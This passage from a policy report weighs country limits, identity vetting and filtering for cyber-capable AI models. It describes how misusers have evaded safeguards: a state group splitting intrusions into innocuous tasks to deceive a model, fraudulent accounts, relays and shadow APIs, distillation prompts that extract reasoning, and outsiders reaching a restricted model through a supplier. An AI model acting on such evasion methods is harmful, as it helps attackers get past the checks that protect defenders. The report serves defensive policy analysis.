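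The extortionist in Florida could probably get Defense Access too, if he had a valid driving licence and a plausible story about research. An identity check shows who he is but little about what he intends. It may still deter him, because the service would have a record of his crimes under his own name and local police could arrest him. The check has far less effect on someone in Moscow, where American police can't make arrests.

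### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI arrived at a similar system by different reasoning. When it announced Trusted Access for Cyber, it noted that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI often can't tell which from the wording, so it checks the user and lets approved defenders make a wider range of requests.

In April 2026 OpenAI offered vetted users a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI still had to choose whom to admit first, and it began with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers, which it planned to expand.

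OpenAI also demonstrated the model to about 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government and briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as businesses (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI also gave the model to the official AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain, and a strict citizenship rule would have excluded the British one.

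The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes the two levels OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialist models for finding flaws and confirming they are exploitable.

Vetted users can get far more help with advanced cybersecurity work than ordinary users. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A defender without approval therefore gets little more help with such work than one in a barred country.

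### Filtering by task

A filter screens requests by their content, regardless of who sent them. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block clearly harmful requests, such as those to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as requests to search for flaws, which a defender might make just as easily as an attacker.

The classifiers block harmful requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest programmers. The wider margin allowed Anthropic to offer the model's other abilities to the general public.

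A filter treats all six users the same, provided they can open an account. Neither the extortionist nor the Hamburg hospital can easily get an exploit. So a filter works best combined with vetting, with the public getting the filtered model and approved defenders getting exemptions.

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a general version of this approach called differential access, which aims to give defenders a head start. Developers would promote the widest possible use of tools that carry little risk and manage access to riskier ones based on who is asking. They would deny access to the most dangerous tools by default, with exceptions for a small number of trusted defenders. Developers therefore have to decide who should get a capability first, as well as who should never get it. A country limit only excludes users and does nothing to get the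 tool to defenders such as hospitals.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign each system to a tier instead of leaving this to the companies. The body would use tests of dangerous capability among other evidence, and calling a powerful system educational could not move it to a lower tier. This would answer some of the complaints about companies choosing their own favourites, but somebody would still have to review every applicant.

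### Who can use the leading models in December 2026

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, is the same model as the public Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards. It is available at every level of the verification programme, so an independent researcher with a paid personal plan can apply to use it. It is stronger than its predecessor, which about 50 organisations had in April. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme.

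Access still depends on nationality in a few cases. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector teams in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). More important, Anthropic and the United States government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. A German power grid operator that wanted this access for its testers would need a review involving Washington, even though no published rule excludes Germans.

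OpenAI's general country restrictions, which exclude users in China, presumably apply to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its less restricted version is open only to approved Daybreak users. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a separate specialist model of that name on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*, reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first.

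Both companies exclude China, but access to the most capable version of their technology depends mainly on what an applicant does and whether the applicant can prove it, rather than on country.

### What each approach costs

Vetting is more precise than any of the five country rules because it can distinguish the Hamburg hospital from a criminal gang in the same city, but it is far from perfect. Bloomberg News reported that a few outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when only about 50 organisations were supposed to have access. Filters can target tasks precisely, but they can't identify why a user wants a task done.

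A country limit is the fastest to impose, because a provider can block connections from a listed country within hours. Checking ownership or citizenship takes much longer. Anthropic took about six months to expand its vetting from a hand-picked group to a programme that anyone in a supported country could apply to, and its Red Team reviews have since taken longer than the two-week target because of high demand. In an emergency, a government might reasonably use a temporary country limit while a provider sets up its checks.

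Vetting also costs more to run. If 200,000 organisations applied and each application took half a working day, the reviews would keep about 450 people busy for a year. Anthropic's two-day target suggests that it spends much less than half a day on most Defense Access applications, so it presumably learns less about each applicant. Blocking a country takes almost no staff time, but the provider loses sales, and the excluded defenders bear a loss that does not appear in the provider's accounts.

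Favouritism is a serious problem for vetting, because a provider could favour its largest customers or its investors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security business, and two AI companies now help decide who has it. The Stimson Center argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and American agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

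Country limits don't solve this, because a government can add or remove a country during a trade dispute. Publishing the criteria helps with both country limits and vetting. An applicant who fails Anthropic's Red Team review can see which proof was missing, whereas companies left off Lutnick's list of approved organisations in June had no published standard to meet. Applicants should also be able to appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic's terms let rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

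Small organisations do badly under most of these systems. A country limit treats a clinic and a bank alike, and shuts out clinics only in listed countries. Vetting favours organisations that already have certificates, a security department and staff to fill in forms. Anthropic lets approved security firms use the model for clients, who receive the finished work without prompting the model themselves. A hospital with no security team could get help that way. In August the company also built Mythos 5 into its code-scanning product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad.

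### A short list plus vetting

The approaches work better together than separately. Once a model crossed the threshold, a rule could require the provider to filter dangerous requests from the general public and to vet anyone who wanted the filters relaxed. Organisations with headquarters or controlling owners in a few named countries could not apply, nor could people living there, but nobody would be excluded for their citizenship alone.

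Under this rule the researcher in Chicago, the hospital and the London programmer could all apply for full access, but the Singapore subsidiary and the American in Beijing could not. Excluding the American is a real drawback, and his employer might reasonably ask for an exception. The extortionist would have to choose between a filtered model and an account under his own name. Anthropic's current policy is close to this, except that its ban on unsupported regions also covers ordinary use.

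A narrower ban would be easier to justify. If the filters work, letting a student in Shanghai use Fable 5.2 for help with calculus doesn't improve anyone's ability to hack. The argument for refusing her is stronger if the filters fail, but it also applies to the Florida extortionist. A government that wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models has another reason to refuse her, which it should defend on its own merits instead of relying on a hacking test.

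To help decide how long the list should be, a government can repeat the earlier calculation for each country, using that country's share of the harm and the loss to its defenders. Vetting also makes *h* smaller, because it then counts only the harm that people would do after passing the checks. For Germany, the remaining harm is probably small and the loss to defenders is large. For China or Russia, the remaining harm could be substantial, because a state can get an attacker through the checks by giving him genuine papers. A country belongs on the list only if its government is likely to help attackers pass or to force honest users to hand over what they find.

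## Identity checks and evasion through intermediaries

Premise 3 of the case for country limits is that providers can tell which users the limits apply to. Without this, a list of barred countries has no effect. Providers can mostly identify users when a few thousand organisations apply for special access, but mostly can't when hundreds of millions of people use a public model, many of whom never deal with the provider directly.

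### What a check can establish

A know-your-customer check covers several separate questions, and a provider needs different evidence for each.

| Question | Usual evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real person? | A live selfie that matches a photo ID | Whether that person will be the one using the account |
| Is the document genuine? | The physical document, or the signed chip in a modern passport | Whether a state issued it in a false name |
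| What is the person's nationality? | Passport or national identity card | Any second nationality |
| Where does the person live? | Utility bill, bank statement or tax record | Whether the person has moved since |
| Where is the person now? | The internet address of the connection | Whether the connection runs through another country |
| Who owns the company? | Company register and a declaration of owners | Owners who hide behind other people's names |
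| Is the customer under sanctions? | A search for the name on government lists | Namesakes and new names |

The payment and address details that providers already hold are weak evidence of citizenship. A payment card shows which bank issued it, and a billing address shows where someone receives post. A Chinese researcher in Chicago can have an American card and an Illinois address, while an American in Beijing may have neither. A driving licence doesn't prove citizenship either, because American states also issue licences to foreign residents.

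A passport is much better evidence, but it proves only the citizenship it names. The programmer in London can show a British passport, which doesn't show that he is also Iranian. A rule that admits only certain nationalities is therefore easier to check than one that excludes certain nationalities, because applicants will show a document that helps them and withhold one that doesn't. The June 2026 order was the easier kind, since it admitted only American citizens and permanent residents. But roughly half of Americans have no passport, and a birth certificate has no photograph to compare with the applicant.

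### Why Anthropic could not sort its users in June

Anthropic began asking some consumer users for a government ID and a selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. When the order arrived two months later, Anthropic still had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone.

A request to a hosted model normally identifies an account, which the provider can link to an email address and a means of payment. The provider can't look up the user's nationality if it has never recorded it. Noelle Murata of the security firm Xcape similarly said in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) that companies did not design their location blocks and login systems to enforce nationality rules in real time.

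Business accounts are even harder to check because a company may send all its requests through one account. The provider could verify the company and still not know whether an American or an Indian engineer typed a given request. The employer would have to keep its own record of who may use the model, as American defence contractors already do for controlled technical drawings.

With enough notice, a provider could record each user's nationality once and check the record at each request. The lookup would be almost instant. Most of the effort would go into enrolling users, handling failures and keeping other people off verified accounts.

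### What the companies now ask for

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an individual must present a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as well as a passport or national identity card, so it can verify people without learning their citizenship. A company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The published list doesn't include proof of ownership, even though Anthropic bars companies based on who owns them, so its staff would have to look that up elsewhere.

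Organisations and researchers who want fewer cyber safeguards face further requirements, many of which concern what happens after the identity check. A program usually gets access to a model by sending an API key, which works like a long password, so anyone who steals the key can use the account. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant login. Red Team Access already requires that kind of login, as well as company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

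OpenAI asks individuals who apply to Daybreak to verify their identity, have a paid plan and use a physical security key, a small device for logging in. Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, it accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI has also introduced identity checks outside its security programme, which the research firm Forrester discusses in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*.

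Google opened a similar scheme, Fairwind, in September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners and listed governments, infrastructure operators and large technology platforms as the first groups to be admitted. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. The organisation must then limit access to its security staff, give each user a separate login and track what they do.

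These schemes leave organisations to do much of the checking of their own users. For example, Google vets a hospital, which then vets its technicians. This is sensible because an employer knows its staff far better than an AI company could, but it makes the whole system depend on the customer's honesty. None of the published requirements includes sorting an organisation's users by citizenship.

### Following one request

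Suppose a technician at the Hamburg hospital uses a security product from a Munich software firm to check whether a piece of code is safe. The firm buys its AI through a relay, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. The relay buys access to Claude from Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models.

The Munich firm knows the hospital and perhaps the technician's login, the relay knows the Munich firm, and Amazon knows the relay. Anthropic's country rules are supposed to apply, but these three companies stand between it and the hospital, and it may see nothing of the exchange.

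Amazon keeps some evidence. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers, and that its staff may review what the automatic filters flag. Amazon doesn't share the stored traffic with the model's developer, and it makes customers responsible for what their end users do. Anthropic also sells a separate service through Amazon that it runs itself, Claude Platform on AWS, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains. Anthropic may therefore see much more about some customers who pay Amazon for Claude than about others.

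Relays hide users more thoroughly. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs for running relays. By default, none of them gave each customer a separate credential at the model provider, so hundreds of customers can look like one to the provider. Providers' account structures also make it difficult to separate customers. Anthropic, for example, lets an organisation divide its direct account into at most 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers can't give each one its own. OpenRouter, a large relay that discloses where it sends requests, reports 10 million users.

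The simplest remedy is to forbid intermediaries. OpenAI does this for Daybreak, whose users may not resell their access, pass it on or build it into a product for customers. Anthropic is slightly more flexible. It lets security firms do work for clients, but only after approving each service separately, and it doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also keeps most Bedrock customers out of its verification programme, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme requires.

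Banning intermediaries would be far too disruptive for ordinary models, since much of the software industry reaches those models through them. The provider could instead require every intermediary to check its own customers, keep records and impose the same duties on any intermediary it supplies. This works only if somebody audits the intermediaries, because a dishonest one would sign the contract and ignore it.

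A pass-through check is stronger, because the provider verifies the end user and the intermediary only carries the request. Anthropic already does this on a small scale. Someone who uses Claude through a third-party platform can follow a link to Anthropic's verification portal, prove their identity and connect the result to their account on the platform. A country rule could use a similar method without revealing names. An approved checker would issue a signed statement that a user is eligible, and the user's software would attach it to each request. The statement would have to be tied to the user's device. Otherwise, a relay could attach one eligible customer's statement to all the traffic it carries.

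Privacy rules sometimes conflict with efforts to detect intermediaries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, still being rolled out, that stores activity data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer instead of to Anthropic's staff. A bank whose password had been stolen would act on such a warning, but a shell company set up by a foreign intelligence service would learn from it that it had been noticed. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, so the original check on each customer matters even more.

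### What banks and cloud companies have tried

Banks have dealt with the same problem for decades. American banks have to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For most companies, they also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the business and one person who controls it. They then watch for transactions that don't fit the customer.

A bank that moves money for another bank's customers is in much the same position as Anthropic when users reach its models through a relay. Regulators expect the bank to examine the other bank's controls. For transfers of $3,000 or more, American banks must also pass on the sender's name and address with the payment. An AI provider has no such information to rely on, because no law requires relays to collect it or pass it on.

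Banks don't stop most money laundering, even though they check their customers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure doesn't count the crimes that these checks deterred or the convictions that bank records later supported. It is still a reason not to expect a new industry's checks to keep out determined, well-funded customers.

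In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. To find out which customers were foreign, they would first have had to ask all of them. The proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably would not have covered ordinary API access to a finished model.

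The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the reports on AI training. The order that had called for the identity checks, from Trump's first term, stayed in place, but no final rule seems to have followed. The Cloud Security Act would rely on voluntary reports instead.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose customer checks for buyers of large amounts of computing power, based partly on anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that enforcement without later audits encourages secret evasion. These buyers are easier to check than API users under a country limit, because few organisations buy thousands of advanced chips and inspectors can visit a data centre but not everyone with a chatbot account.

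### The arithmetic of ten million accounts

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to barred users. Its identity check catches 95 per cent of the barred users and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of everyone else.

The check stops 950 barred users and misses 50. It also rejects 99,990 of the 9,999,000 legitimate users, or 1 per cent. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it rejects are barred. If staff spent two hours on each rejected case, the work would take more than 200,000 hours, or about a year for 110 people.

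A better detection rate would hardly help. A check that caught every barred user would stop only 50 more of them and would still wrongly turn away 99,990 other people. Cutting the rate of wrongful rejection to 0.1 per cent would spare about 90,000 of those people. Because barred users are so rare, even a small error rate among everyone else means that the check wrongly rejects far more people than it correctly stops.

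The results change if the provider vets only people who want the version with fewer safeguards. Suppose 20,000 accounts apply, including 200 of the 1,000 barred users, who are more likely than others to want it. With the same error rates, the check stops 190 barred users, misses 10 and wrongly rejects 198 of the 19,800 legitimate applicants. Almost half of the people it rejects are then barred users. One employee could spend two hours reviewing each of the 388 rejections in less than half a working year, and could correct many of the mistakes.

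The other 800 barred users could still use the public model, so this approach depends on that model's filters. The 10 who got past the checks would also have a much more dangerous tool than the 50 in the first example, and the provider would need to watch its approved users closely. Both drawbacks seem acceptable for the sake of sparing nearly 100,000 people, as long as the filters work.

### How excluded users get in

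Users in blocked countries already buy access from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models in places where the developer does not. Among papers accepted by two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They went on to identify 17 such services and 187 papers that used them. Most of the researchers who wrote these papers worked in places such as China where access is restricted. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

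The people studied were researchers doing ordinary work, so the study isn't direct evidence about hackers. It does show that a country block alone didn't keep out people with modest budgets and no special skill in evasion.

However, the services cheated many buyers. The researchers tested 24 models offered by three of the services, and 11 failed a test meant to identify the advertised model from its answers. One Google model answered about 84 per cent of medical questions correctly through the official service but only about 37 per cent through the shadow services. Barred users who pay for a leading model but receive a cheap one have not really evaded the limit.

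Relays have continued to sell new models as they come out. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra (which OpenAI rates Critical) or both. Half of the relays charged less than the official price, and all of them let individuals sign up. In the first round of tests, the answers from nine relays differed noticeably from the official model's. The other eleven showed no clear difference, although the method could have missed a relay that swapped models only some of the time. Five relays reported thousands more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests.

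Wu and colleagues connected from the United States and did not choose the relays at random, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of users in barred countries gets through. They also tested the public versions of the models, with the normal safeguards. A relay can read everything that passes through it, so an intelligence service that used one would risk revealing its targets to strangers. A service with enough money would set up its own intermediary or open accounts directly.

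People also evade the limits by using accounts under false or borrowed identities. Anthropic said one operation used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to try to copy its models' abilities, ThePrint reports. Some attackers instead steal an honest customer's credentials. The original identity check doesn't help then, because it correctly identified the victim. The provider can notice the theft only from a change in how someone uses the account.

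### The 2025 espionage campaign

The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 had to get accounts and also deceive the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group's software split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. At its peak, the software sent thousands of requests, several per second.

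The pace and persistence of the attack eventually exposed the group. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It did not explain how the group had obtained its accounts, so it is unclear which identity check would have stopped it. Monitoring behaviour worked after the country rule had failed, but only after a handful of intrusions had succeeded.

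Today's vetting would make the group's cover story harder to maintain. In 2025 the operators only had to say they were security testers, whereas a firm that wants Red Team Access now has to prove it. A state could produce the paperwork, but would have to prepare it in advance and would lose the front company if Anthropic connected the company to an attack.

Evasion has continued. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's next major review of misuse, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Such reports count only the users Anthropic caught, so they show that people get around country rules but not how often.

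### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders from a private online chat got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then used information from an earlier data breach at another company to help guess where the model was. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

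Checking the nationality of Anthropic's customers would not have kept the group out, because it got access through a supplier. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If 5,000 people have access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent in the first month and 78 per cent within three.

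Lindner also concluded that if a chat group could break in, China must already have done so. Nobody has published evidence of a Chinese break-in, but his reasoning is hard to dismiss because a foreign intelligence service has more time and money than a few hobbyists and can recruit or threaten employees. Vetting programmes reduce this risk by limiting the number of users. Anthropic's cap of 25 people per organisation for Specialized Access reduces it far more than a passport check would.

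### When a leaky barrier is still worth having

A check can be worthwhile even if some attackers get past it, because they must pay for false accounts and replace the ones that are closed. Suppose a false account costs $200 and the provider closes it after five days. An attacker who needs 20 accounts running at once for a month will use 120 accounts and spend $24,000. A criminal who expects to make $10,000 will give up. If the provider closes each account after one day, the attacker needs 600 accounts and spends $120,000. Faster detection therefore raises the attacker's costs as effectively as stricter checks at sign-up, without turning away honest applicants.

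An intelligence service could easily afford either sum. This is a serious problem for country limits, because the best reason to bar a short list of countries is to slow down their intelligence services. Identity checks work best against students, small companies and ordinary criminals.

The earlier calculation used *e* for the fraction of the listed countries' harm that checks prevent. Suppose intelligence services cause 70 per cent of that harm and checks prevent a tenth of it, while other users cause the remaining 30 per cent and checks prevent four-fifths of that. Then

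*e* = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31

The provider could truthfully say it had turned away about 80 per cent of barred users, even though most of the harm continued. Because 0.31 is still well above zero, a weaker form of premise 3 still holds.

Interruptions set back even a rich attacker. When Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts, it also warned the victims, who could then look for intruders in their networks. Checks and monitoring are most useful against a long operation on a well-defended target, because it offers many chances for detection. They help least when an attacker needs only one good answer, such as a working exploit for a particular flaw.

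A country rule is therefore easiest to justify when the provider serves users directly, limits their number and can link suspicious activity across accounts. Extending it to every customer of every relay would wrongly reject many more people and probably stop few additional spies.

### Privacy and small users

Honest users have to hand over personal data to pass these checks. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for instance to decide an appeal. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data and shares it outside the verification process only when the law requires it. An American court could therefore order the release of a passport scan belonging to a security researcher in Germany. A spy could also use a vetting programme's records to learn who tests the defences of power grids and banks,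 which makes the records a valuable target.

Providers could collect less information by accepting digital identity wallets, which let users prove one fact, such as nationality, without handing over the whole document. EU countries must offer their citizens such a wallet by the end of 2026. Anthropic currently rejects digital and mobile IDs. Some caution is reasonable because a screenshot is easy to fake, but a wallet's signed statement is harder to forge than a photograph of a plastic card.

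The requirements are hardest on individuals. A volunteer who maintains widely used software has to meet the security requirements alone, and one who works under a pseudonym must also reveal their identity to the company. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Large organisations go through a separate process and often have an account manager to call.

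A government that imposed a country limit could reduce this burden by funding an independent body to check small applicants once on behalf of all providers. The volunteer would then show her passport to one organisation instead of three AI companies, and could appeal if the check went wrong.

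## Distillation and open-weight models as substitutes

A Chinese firm that loses access to an American model can wait for an equivalent one that anyone can download. Premise 4 of the case for country limits is that this wait will be long enough to matter. In 2026 the wait for equivalent hacking ability was only about four to seven months, partly because Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones.

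### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to write software as well as a stronger hosted model does. It can go through four steps:

1. The developer chooses prompts. It wants thousands of varied tasks in areas where its own model is weak. It can take them from public code or its users' conversations, or ask the stronger model to invent them.
2. It sends the prompts and saves the answers. A worked solution teaches more than a bare result, so copiers try to get the reasoning too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The developer can then discard bad answers, such as code that doesn't run.
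3. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers it kept.
4. It lets the student practise by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The student attempts new tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The stronger model can help by writing tasks or marking attempts.

To imitate a saved answer, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

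−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum is zero if the student assigns every token a probability of 1.

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can train the smaller model on the stronger model's text and on the probabilities it assigned to every possible token. Someone copying a model through an API usually sees only the text, so each answer gives them less information to train on.

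### What a student learns from copied answers

A model's style is easier to copy than its abilities. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models' answers nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

Worked solutions transfer much more, at least in mathematics. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Google model. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. The same month, DeepSeek reported that a mid-sized model trained on worked solutions from its larger R1 model scored 73 per cent on that competition, while the same starting model scored 47 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek still thought that surpassing the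 best existing models would take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

An attack on a network can take dozens of steps, each depending on the result of the last, whereas a maths problem is short and has one answer to check. A saved transcript shows a route that worked for the stronger model. If a student model trained on such transcripts makes a mistake that the stronger model never made, none of its examples cover the situation it is in.

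Small weaknesses add up over a long task. The Last Ones, the British cyber range that imitates a company network, has 32 steps. If the steps are independent and failures can't be recovered from, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 52 per cent of runs. At 95 per cent per step, it finishes 19 per cent.

Models can often recover from mistakes, and practice is a good way to learn how. Practice requires simulated networks that respond to commands, reset after each attempt and score the result automatically. A developer copying a stronger model can ask it to help build these networks, but won't get them just by buying a million of its answers.

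### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
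| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

Hacking isn't on the list, but a model that codes well and can operate tools for hours has much of what an attacker needs.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months this would be seven or eight exchanges a day, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. A usage cap low enough to catch such an account would also catch many paying customers. Use per account varied widely, though. Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

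Detection therefore depends on finding links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

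Anthropic published no logs and included no reply from the three companies in its account. It had reasons to accuse them, since it competes with them and supports export controls, but the American government has since made similar accusations. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

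Some details of the agencies' advisory are unreliable. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot added this data very late in training.

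The reported scale has grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September account covered seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. That is more than nine times the February total for all three companies. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. A company can collect 151 million exchanges and learn little that it couldn't have learned another way.

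### Defences and what they cost honest users

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning and coordinated activity across accounts. It shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the account types that copiers used most often to get in.

A single prompt used to copy a model usually looks innocent. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. But a university testing Claude on 20,000 similar questions, or a bank using it to sort complaints, might look much the same.

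The provider can then close a suspicious account, which an honest customer would notice and could appeal. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend subtly altering the answers so that the copier trains on worse data. The copier may not notice for weeks, but an honest customer whom the provider has flagged by mistake may not notice either. A hospital technician who gets a slightly wrong fix for a security flaw is worse off than one who gets a refusal. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies test the quality of the data they collect to detect altered answers, so honest customers may be the least likely to notice them.

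Anthropic put undisclosed limits on suspected copying into Fable 5, and later apologised. Customers have good reason to object to secret limits, because they can't rely on a model for security work if they don't know whether the provider is deliberately making its answers worse.

Some copying doesn't involve fraudulent accounts. ClawBeat reports that Chinese companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with AI models from resellers. Martindale describes this as much harder to stop than direct attacks. An honest customer may have written the prompts, so checking nationality at sign-up wouldn't have helped.

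### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 gave governments a chance to measure how close a leading Chinese model had come. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June, and with the strongest American models:

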